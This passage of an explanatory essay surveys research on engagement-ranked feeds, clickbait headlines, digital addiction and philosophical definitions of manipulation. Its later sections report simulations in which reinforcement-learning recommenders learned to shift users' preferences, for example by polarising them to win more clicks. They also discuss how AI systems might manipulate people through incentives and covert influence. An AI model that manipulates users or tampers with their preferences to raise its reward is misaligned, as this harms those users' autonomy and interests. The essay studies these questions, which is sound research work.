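Outsiders cannot tell from the published code how often either happens. Narayanan notes that Twitter withheld its trained models and the data behind them to protect users' privacy, so outsiders could not run the system to see which tweets it promoted. Even the weights were stored separately from the code, because platforms change them so often. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 version depends on a model, list or setting that X has not released. That version also uses Grok, X's language model, to annotate, moderate and help rank posts, and X has not published the instructions it gives Grok. Researchers therefore have to look at what appears on users'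 screens to learn what a feed amplifies.

### Twitter's ranking against the newest tweets

Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one for 806 US users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, saying which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to an out-group and how it made them feel about each side.

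The algorithm's political tweets were angrier and more hostile:

| Share of political tweets that | Newest tweets | Algorithm's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| expressed hostility to an out-group | 38% | 46% |
| came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

Someone who reads ten political tweets would therefore see about one more angry tweet than in the chronological feed, where more than half were already angry. The algorithm showed people more of the anger that was already on Twitter. Across all tweets, anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations, about twice as much as sadness or anxiety. Readers also felt angrier and slightly happier.

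The last two rows of the table show that the algorithm increased the share of tweets from the other side more than the share from the reader's own. This counts against the idea that algorithms trap people in a "filter bubble", where they see only their own side. The political tweets it selected still left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their out-group and slightly better about their in-group.

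Milli and colleagues also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices 0.18 standard deviations less than the newest political tweets.

The researchers also built a feed ranked by those answers instead of by predicted engagement. For each person, they took the roughly 20 tweets that person had already rated, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, and readers felt happier.

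But the re-ranking had a side effect. Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. An East Sider with such a feed would see fewer West Siders blaming East Siders for the lead in the water, but about as many East Siders blaming West Siders. When tweets had equal ratings, choosing the one without hostility reduced this problem without lowering readers' ratings. The researchers had far fewer tweets to choose from than a platform does, only 20 per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to recommend.

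The experiment measured the effect of Twitter's whole algorithm, which adds tweets from strangers and reorders those from followed accounts, so it does not show how much of the extra anger came from the scoring formula. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than US adults. But the main results held when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets' content, so they do not depend on participants seeing hostility where there was none.

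### Three feeds on Bluesky

Milli and colleagues could observe Twitter's algorithm but not change it. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, and a team led by the psychologist William Brady used this to run an experiment during the 2024 US presidential election. The study appeared in *Nature*, and this account is based on Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*.

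The team recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks:

- an engagement-based feed, built to resemble the ranking on X and Meta's platforms
- a reverse-chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which moved the most prolific accounts down, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive conversation more likely

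The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed the participants every week. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. If 20 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed were of this kind, the engagement-based feed would have about 27 before the election and 36 after it.

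People with the engagement-based feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. Because people were assigned to feeds at random, their real networks should have been about equally hostile in all three groups. The difference in perception therefore came from what each feed selected. This real-world result parallels the earlier laboratory finding that people who read an angrier set of tweets thought the whole network was angrier.

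The engagement-based feed also led its users to underestimate how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, though the researchers had expected a different distortion. Someone who sees insults all day may conclude that nobody minds them, even if most people scroll past in disgust.

None of this significantly changed how much the participants posted, liked or shared. Brady concluded that engagement-based ranking affects people's information environment more reliably than it affects their actions, at least over two months.

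Users of the diversified feed saw less toxic and outraged content than those with the engagement-based feed, and they judged more accurately what others found appropriate. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more. Brady said in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* that the team was not making a "top-down decision about content itself", only evening out how much different users were heard. That description fits the change to prolific accounts better than it fits the other changes, since lowering the odds of toxic posts is a decision about content. Because the feed combined several changes, comparing the three groups does not show which changes helped.

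Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement-based feed there only imitated commercial ones, but it amplified the same broad kinds of content as Twitter's own algorithm had more than a year earlier. The Twitter result is therefore unlikely to have come only from one company's settings.

### Do the feeds change political attitudes?

People can see more hostile posts without changing their opinions. The largest early test took place during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta replaced some users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

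*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises that study because Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. The usual feed was therefore more restrictive than normal for part of the study period. This seriously weakens conclusions about how much misinformation the algorithm normally spreads. It is a weaker objection to the result on attitudes, although a more restrictive feed would presumably have had less influence on those too.

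Gauthier and colleagues had another explanation for the missing effect. Nearly everyone in the Meta study had already been using the algorithm, so the experiment tested the effect of switching it off. If an algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, posts from those accounts will still appear in their chronological feed after the switch.

To test this, they recruited active US users of X in the summer of 2023 and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Their main results come from the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could compare switching the algorithm on with switching it off.

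Switching the algorithmic feed off did not significantly affect any of the political attitudes measured, which agrees with the Meta result. Switching it on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. It made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. It also made them 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

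The algorithm also affected whom people followed. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly political activists. A chronological feed would have shown them 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it would have shown people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts. This supports the explanation for the missing effect.

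This isn't proof, because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had kept the default. They were older and better educated, for example. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the gap between the effects of switching on and switching off, but the two groups may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they want control over what they see. The effects of switching on were also measured in fewer people, about 1,200 compared with more than 3,700 for switching off.

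The shift in opinion may also reflect X's particular feed more than engagement-based ranking in general. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, compared with 3% for liberal posts. Users' reactions or X's other ranking choices could have produced that tilt, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

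### Why polarization is harder to move

Gauthier and colleagues found that neither switching X's algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarization, or how much people dislike the opposing side, after seven weeks. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm's tweets made readers feel worse about their out-group, but they asked for reactions straight after each tweet. These findings are compatible, since tweets can irritate people every day without changing their general feelings about the other party, perhaps because they already disliked it strongly.

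*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment on X in which researchers moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down in people's feeds. This affected how people felt about the opposing side.

The results probably differ partly because switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. On X, the algorithmic feed contained more posts from activists, but it also had 21.5% more from entertainment accounts, and jokes and celebrity gossip may dilute the effect of the hostile posts. An experiment that moves only the hostile posts isolates their influence, so it shows that this kind of content can matter. The studies by Meta's academic partners and by Gauthier and colleagues are better guides to what happened when people changed feeds.

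### Do hostile posts keep people on a platform?

The evidence on behaviour is just as mixed. People who switched on X's algorithm were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut down their use of the platform, so the ranking seems to achieve its commercial purpose. But the hostile posts may not be responsible, because the re-ranking experiment on X did not significantly change the usual measures of engagement, and people on Bluesky enjoyed the less toxic feed at least as much.

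One possible reason is that another post takes the place of each one that re-ranking moves down, and it may hold people's attention just as well. Enjoyment and time spent are also separate outcomes. Someone who stops getting into arguments might like a platform more but spend ten minutes less on it each day, so the company would lose revenue even though a survey would show an improvement.

### How the loop could feed itself

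Engagement-based ranking does not necessarily get worse with time. Critics often argue that it does, because people react to angry posts, receive more of them and then react to those as well. But suppose a parent replies to 2% of the angry posts they see and 0.2% of the calm ones. If the feed doubles the number of angry posts, the parent will reply to about twice as many of them. Replies divided by impressions will still be 2%, so software that uses this rate will have no basis for raising its prediction.

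The loop grows only if something else changes. The parent may start following angrier accounts, much as people on X started following conservative activists. Early replies from other users may also have raised a post's score for the next person, since, according to Li and Gao, the 2023 ranking model used records of past engagement.

Ranking by engagement can also change how people write. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed on X but only 11% of the algorithmic one, where posts had almost five times as many likes on average. A newsroom that notices this has a reason to write more like the accounts that do well.

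Experiments that compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one cannot fully measure that last effect. As Milli and colleagues point out, if people learn to write the kind of posts the algorithm promotes, those posts appear in chronological feeds as well. Both feeds would then contain more angry posts, and the difference between them would understate the algorithm's effect.

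## Does a click show what a reader wants?

Defenders of headline testing usually argue that people click on what interests them, so a publisher that picks the headlines that get the most clicks gives readers what they want. This argument relies on what economists call revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose, rather than stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

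Rankings based on people's behaviour can serve them well. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that compared personalised rankings with one bestseller-based order for everyone. Personalisation left consumers substantially better off, though some gained much more than others.

The defence weakens if people often choose things they would rather not have chosen. A party guest may eat a whole bowl of potato chips and then wish the host would stop refilling it. The host sees only the empty bowl and concludes that the guest loves chips.

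### Two selves and one feed

The potato chip example comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), which models the problem mathematically. The platform in their model is trying to make its users happy, so none of its failures come from greed, but it can observe only what users do.

A user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, and the model counts its gains and losses as the user's welfare. Four quantities determine the outcome:

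- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- W, the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time
- q, the "span", or the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- p, the "moreishness", or the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The user then stays for another p/(1 − p) items, because the impulsive self keeps going, and each of these costs W. Adding the two parts gives

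items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both figures are zero. Now suppose that W = 1 and the platform tries three changes to its feed:

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
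| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Slower to deliver | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

All three changes raise engagement by 60%, so an A/B test of visit length would rate them equally. Only the feed that stays interesting for longer makes the user better off. The slower feed is like a slideshow that takes ten pages to name the three schools with lead in their water. Parents would spend longer on it than on a simple list but get less from each page.

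The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit suddenly. If the platform keeps increasing the original feed's moreishness, visits grow from 5 items to 10, by which point the user's welfare has fallen to zero. If moreishness increases any further, the user stops visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

A funny headline can appeal to both the impulsive and the reflective self, so a somewhat more moreish feed (one that is harder to stop reading) can raise welfare if its items also become more valuable. The model therefore implies that engagement alone can't show whether readers are better off, but it doesn't estimate how often engagement and welfare conflict on real sites.

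Clicks may conflict with what readers want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks, especially in very large numbers, over-represent fast, emotional reactions. Users can push back, but they have to give something up. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that profits from longer listening. If livelier music keeps them listening longer and they always open the service anyway, the service gains nothing by switching to calm music. To change what it plays, the listener has to use it less. A news reader would similarly have to ignore some headlines that they are curious about.

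### How much use would people rather avoid?

The best-known estimate comes from an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) reported in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an app that measured their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The details here come from a later policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026).

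One randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

Another group could set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to do so, but 89% set limits, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that they expected to be tempted.

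Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results. They estimated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. That is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced, so the figure depends partly on the model's assumptions. The estimates also varied widely between people, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

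People can use something too much and still benefit from it. The moreish feed in the table, for example, still has positive welfare. The brief estimates that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform may give its users from $50 billion to over $300 billion of value. Cutting back also had only modest effects on well-being. The paid group reported better concentration, but no significant change in happiness or anxiety.

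Later experiments also found small effects. Giving up Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks improved people's well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations. Research by Bursztyn and colleagues suggests a different reason for overuse. People may stay on a platform because they would miss out if they left alone, even though they would prefer that nobody used it.

The 31% figure is now dated, because the experiment took place during the pandemic and before short videos spread to most platforms. The experiment also included nobody under 18. The figure doesn't show how much of the unwanted use comes from optimised headlines or ranking, because people can have trouble putting down a phone for many other reasons.

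### Are stated wishes more reliable?

Defenders of click data can reply that self-reports are no better, because people may report what they think they ought to want. Some of the Twitter users may have done this when they rated the algorithm's political tweets below the newest ones.

The experiment on time limits gives this reply some support. The researchers helped participants set limits that matched the use they had described as ideal, and think merely offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, so they didn't know their own habits very well.

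But setting a limit is a choice, and so is paying to keep it. People's choices in the moment therefore conflict with the choices they make in advance, as well as with what they say they want. Revealed preference can't settle which choice to follow. Allcott and colleagues use the choice made in advance to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but, choosing in advance, would have preferred not to have it.

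Choices made in advance are not always wiser than choices made in the moment. Someone who plans to read only foreign news and then enjoys a story about a lost dog has not necessarily made a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the preferences people have on reflection are their real ones. How much weight those preferences deserve depends partly on how much autonomy matters morally.

They also propose a limited use for surveys, to find out what kind of content a platform has. The platform would ask a sample of users how satisfied they were after a visit and compare their answers with how long they stayed. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish. The pattern would still appear if everyone exaggerated their satisfaction by the same amount, but it could mislead if people feel guilty about long visits and rate them too harshly.

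### What a short test leaves out

A headline test usually ends within hours. If a reader clicks, feels cheated and cancels a subscription the next month, the test still records a success for the headline.

Yan and Miller (2026) looked for such delayed harms in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, which followed the registered readers of a major European newspaper for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. They used a language model to identify articles with emotionally charged, us-against-them language. Readers choose what they read, so comparing those who read many of these articles with those who read few would be misleading. Yan and Miller therefore used two events that changed people's reading for reasons other than their own choices.

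The first was week-to-week variation in what the newspaper published. Readers tended to click on more polarising articles in weeks when their usual topics contained more of them. Each extra click on a polarising article raised a reader's time on the site that week by about 11.6%, although this result was only just significant at the 5% level. Readers opened more articles, but they didn't visit on more days and were no more likely to subscribe.

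The second was a national election. Yan and Miller compared readers in the voting country with readers in a neighbouring country with the same language. During the election, an extra click on a polarising article reduced a non-subscriber's chance of subscribing that week by 1.6 percentage points. Only about 0.6% of non-subscribers subscribed in an average week, so a drop that large can't apply to the typical reader. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Cancellations seemed to rise too, but that estimate is weaker because the election had less influence on what existing subscribers read.

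These results concern articles, and the newspaper did not use algorithmic headline testing. It was also a paper of record, whose readers may be unusually sensitive to anything that looks partisan, so a tabloid might lose nothing. Lost trust is also less certain than critics assume, since Munger and colleagues found that reading clickbait headlines did not reduce trust in the media. But people can trust the media in general and still decide that one newspaper isn't worth paying for.

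Cancellations are so rare that publishers would struggle to measure how a single headline affects them. At Yan and Miller's newspaper, about 0.3% of subscribers cancelled in an average week. By the standard rule of thumb for test size, detecting a 10% relative change in that rate would take about 530,000 subscribers per version, and a single headline is unlikely to have that large an effect. A more practical test would randomly assign subscribers to different headline styles for months.

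Even a long test can mislead, because people may return out of habit. A publisher that counts return visits as satisfaction would then make the same mistake as one that counts clicks.

### Changing the reader

Software that earns its reward over many visits can also succeed by changing what people want, so that they become easier to please. This concern applies mainly to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the most total reward. An ordinary headline test can't learn such a sequence, because it only compares clicks on one story.

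Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) named the problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A system exploits user tampering when it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

In one simulation, a feed shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Seeing right-wing posts raises this user's chance of clicking left-wing ones later, up to 75%.

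Without tampering, 30 left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. If the software instead began with eight right-wing posts, those would bring only 0.8 clicks. It would still get more clicks overall if the user then clicked more than about 51% of the remaining 22 left-wing posts. At the maximum of 75%, the total would be about 17 clicks.

The software learned a strategy of this kind. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mainly showed posts from the opposing side, and in the second half it mainly showed posts that the user now liked more than before. It didn't do this to centrists, whom it could not polarise.

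The result depends on an effect that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into the simulation. A much simpler method, which recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as many clicks. The software therefore gained little from tampering, although it learned to tamper each time they retrained it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used another simulation to compare a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead. It scored the items each recommender chose, in arbitrary units, by users' preferences at the time and by the preferences they had started with.

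| Recommender | Engagement, by current preferences | Value, by initial preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users would have found its items worthless by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less. The penalised one lost some engagement but stayed much closer to what users had first wanted.

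Initial preferences are only a rough standard, because people often have good reasons to change. A parent who reads about lead in the water may come to want more news about city pipes. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that freezes people's tastes, so they also base their penalty on how preferences would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They deliberately chose a simulation in which shifting preferences would benefit the system, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

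Evidence from deployed systems is harder to interpret. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave randomly selected users a greater chance of seeing videos in which celebrities urged them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

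Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed an existing taste. The recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them, and it recommended more after those users responded. This shows that a real system can learn from a brief change and keep people watching longer. The platform's staff started the campaign, and the recommender seems to have followed users' tastes instead of changing them, so the result isn't evidence of tampering. The researchers describe it as a better match between users and content, but they didn't measure whether people who stayed up later were glad they had.

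Feeds can also change people without any plan to do so. For example, the shift in opinions among people who switched on X's algorithm could have been a side effect of ranking posts by predicted engagement. To find tampering, a researcher would need to compare a recommender that is rewarded for later visits with an otherwise identical one that isn't. The evidence would be that the first recommender tends to show posts that get little engagement at first and lead to later visits only because they change the user.

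## When does persuasion become manipulation?

People can spend more time on a site than they want to even if no one has manipulated them. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, first describes it broadly, as a means of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Every headline that stops someone from scrolling past fits this description, but so do good arguments and threats.

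*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes persuasion, coercion and manipulation using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late on summer evenings. If she argues that more customers come on long evenings, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them. If she holds a gun to their heads, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. In both cases, the staff understand their situation and decide how to respond. If the gun is a convincing fake, she is manipulating them, because she has made them misjudge their options.

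### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence. Manipulators steer people's decisions without those people knowing, usually by exploiting a weakness such as a cognitive bias or a low mood. An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. For example, smokers who see a frightening photograph on a cigarette packet know roughly why it is there and how it is supposed to work. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to print the photographs so that smokers would take up drinking instead.

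For Susser and colleagues, the clearest real case of manipulation comes from a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported in 2017. It described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 at moments when they felt anxious or useless. Few of those teenagers would have known why a particular advertisement appeared just then. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the tool was for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues don't think Uber manipulated drivers by telling those who tried to log off that they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings figure, because drivers could see what the company was doing. But they would worry if Uber secretly timed the message for when a driver's bills were due.

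Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. He hides nothing, yet she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk adds the example of a moderate Republican who knows that radical accounts on Twitter are trying to provoke her, but still resents the left more after reading them.

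Susser and colleagues reply with a case of their own. Someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink has friends who parade martinis in front of them. If the drinker sees what the friends are doing and gives in anyway, the drinker has acted for bad reasons, but the decision is still their own. This view doesn't fit ordinary usage very well, since most people would call the father manipulative. It still matters for headlines, because readers who recognise a trick can take it into account.

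Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on the victim. On this view, if a buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to pride, no manipulation took place, whatever the salesman intended. Governments might then conclude that they should train the public to be more alert and leave the salesmen alone. Susser and colleagues partially answer this objection by also judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A practice can meet that definition even if some readers see through it.

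### Mistakes, reflection and carelessness

In a 1996 paper, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires, emotions and attention all have ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the decision. On his account, manipulators try to move people away from these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false suspicions. Werner's critical discussion, *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), calls Noggle's the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept.

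In Noggle's version, the manipulator must regard the resulting belief or emotion as faulty, so an editor who sincerely believes a false headline has made an error but hasn't manipulated anyone. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard.

Susser and colleagues argue that people can also manipulate someone towards an ideal. Suppose the martini drinker worries about gaining weight, and other friends secretly plan to post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them. The drinker ends up better informed and makes a better decision, but would probably feel manipulated after learning of the plan. Nagging and peer pressure are a different problem for Noggle, because they can work without creating a false belief or unsuitable emotion. To cover them, he revised his account in 2025 and now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can include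 acting against one's own better judgement.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this definition, subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a sign warning of deer on the road clearly isn't, and a website redesigned to steer customers towards the most expensive products is borderline. Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025) rewords the definition as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He doesn't expect any single definition to cover every case.

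The word "sufficiently" is a difficulty because, as Susser and colleagues point out, it is a value judgement. If the police are justified in tricking a kidnapper, they have presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they should, and the trick would no longer count as manipulation. Sunstein's 2015 paper answers that the word refers to how much reflection takes place, not to whether the influence is justified. That still leaves open how much reflection is sufficient before a click. People decide whether to open an article in a second or two, and it would be strange to demand much more.

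Sunstein's examples also fit poorly with his most recent definition. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation "a form of trickery". Yet he had just illustrated it with an obvious attempt, telling the interviewer how dispirited he would be if people disliked his book and mentioning his two children and two dogs.

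Klenk thinks that what all these cases share is carelessness. On his account, a person acts manipulatively if and only if both of these are true:

- the person uses some method to get somebody else to do, think or feel something
- the person disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the other may have for doing, thinking or feeling it

One test is whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had shown people no reasons. The designers of a meditation app, for example, are manipulating users if they chose its reminders to increase engagement "no matter what", but not if they chose them because the reminders show users why it is worth meditating now.

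On Klenk's account, the father's guilt trip is manipulation, but the friends' planting of the calorie articles is not, because they picked articles that give real reasons not to drink. Much ordinary selling also counts as manipulation, as does much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

### Verdicts on the five headlines

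None of these philosophers wrote about the school-water story, but their definitions imply whether each of its five headlines is manipulative. The table covers the case where the writer knows all the facts and the newsroom shows the headlines to readers at random. "Yes" means the headline would count as manipulative.

| Headline | Hidden influence | Leading people away from ideals | Too little reflection | Carelessness about reasons |
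| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain: "Lead above legal limit at 3 of 40 city schools, inspectors find" | No | No | No | Only if clicks alone decided |
| Negative: "Toxic lead contaminates water at three city schools" | Probably not | Only if the writer thinks the alarm is excessive | Borderline | Depends on why the editor chose it |
| Withholding: "Inspectors tested the water at 40 city schools. Here's what they found" | No | Only if the writer thinks it will waste readers' attention | Probably | Probably |
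| Group appeal: "East Siders, the three schools with lead in the water are all ours" | No | Only if the writer wants unjustified resentment | Borderline | Depends on why the editor chose it |
| Misleading: "City schools are poisoning children with lead" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accounts agree only about the misleading headline, which would be a lie if its writer knew the facts. They differ most over the withholding headline. Its readers can see that the result is missing, so on the hidden-influence view they are in the same position as the martini drinker. Sunstein's definition suggests that they are manipulated, because they lack the fact that would help them decide whether to open the story. *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, Sunstein's short summary of his book, lists hiding crucial information as one way to manipulate people.

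Sunstein's 2015 paper also suggests that manipulation often leaves people feeling justifiably betrayed. A parent who opens the story and finds their child's school on the list is unlikely to feel betrayed, but someone from another city who finds nothing useful might, even though both saw the same headline.

The negative headline is accurate but leaves out the 37 schools that passed. Sunstein notes that people can reasonably call even a truthful product label manipulative if it makes one feature look more important than it is. Whether this headline does so depends on what parents conclude about the other schools.

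The verdict on the group appeal would change if the publisher used location data to show it only to East Siders while they assumed that everyone in the city saw the same front page, because the influence would then be partly hidden. Susser and colleagues think targeting is not necessary for manipulation but makes a hidden influence more worrying.

Klenk's account has the strangest result, because even the plain headline can count as manipulative. Two newsrooms could publish it word for word. In one, an editor chose it because it tells parents what the inspectors found. In the other, software chose it because it got the most clicks, and would have chosen any other version that got more. On Klenk's account, only the second newsroom acted manipulatively. This seems wrong as a judgement of the headline, since both sets of readers learned the same facts. It makes more sense as a judgement of the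 newsroom, whose readers got an honest headline by luck.

To apply the four definitions, an investigator would need to know what readers understood about the influence, what the writer believed, how much the headline let readers work out for themselves, and how the newsroom chose it. A click-through rate is not enough to decide whether a headline is manipulative under any of these definitions.

### Can software without intentions manipulate people?

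In the second newsroom, people may have intended nothing worse than to increase traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that, much like a headline test, tries out variations of a digital platform and keeps those that increase some behaviour. The algorithm could well end up using influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. Some philosophers therefore drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Others keep it and conclude that the software does something merely "manipulation-like", or blame designers who didn't take enough care.

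Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, divide the problem into questions about incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't define manipulation, because they think researchers haven't yet agreed on how to measure any of the four.

A system has an incentive to change something about people if the change would increase its reward. For a headline test, the possible route is

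wording → reader's belief → click → reward

A false belief can raise or lower the click-through rate, as the earlier example of "Lead found in city schools' water" showed. The same software can therefore favour headlines that mislead readers at one site and headlines that inform them properly at another.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" without implying anything about minds. In their sense, a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Under one test they discuss, from their co-author Henry Ashton, the system must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it.

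Thompson sampling arguably passes this test for clicks. The software can choose among several headlines, records every click, estimates how likely each headline is to get one, and is rewarded for clicks. It fails the test for false beliefs because it neither records nor predicts what people believe, and it would fail even if every click came from a reader who had misunderstood the headline. A system that estimated each reader's mood and chose headlines to match would come much closer to intending to exploit that mood.

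Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Readers usually can't tell that a headline test is running, but it isn't obvious that this matters. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know that a system exists, how its makers trained it or how it reaches decisions, and that nobody has settled which kind of ignorance counts as covertness. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness only as a proxy for manipulation, because manipulation can also be open, as in some guilt trips.

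Carroll and colleagues find it plausible that clickbait and angry posts spread partly because recommenders on real platforms learned to exploit people's reactions. They point out that platforms have had to demote such posts deliberately. They also acknowledge that supply and demand could explain some of the spread. The success of lower-quality news on Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement, supports that caution.

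### Who is responsible?

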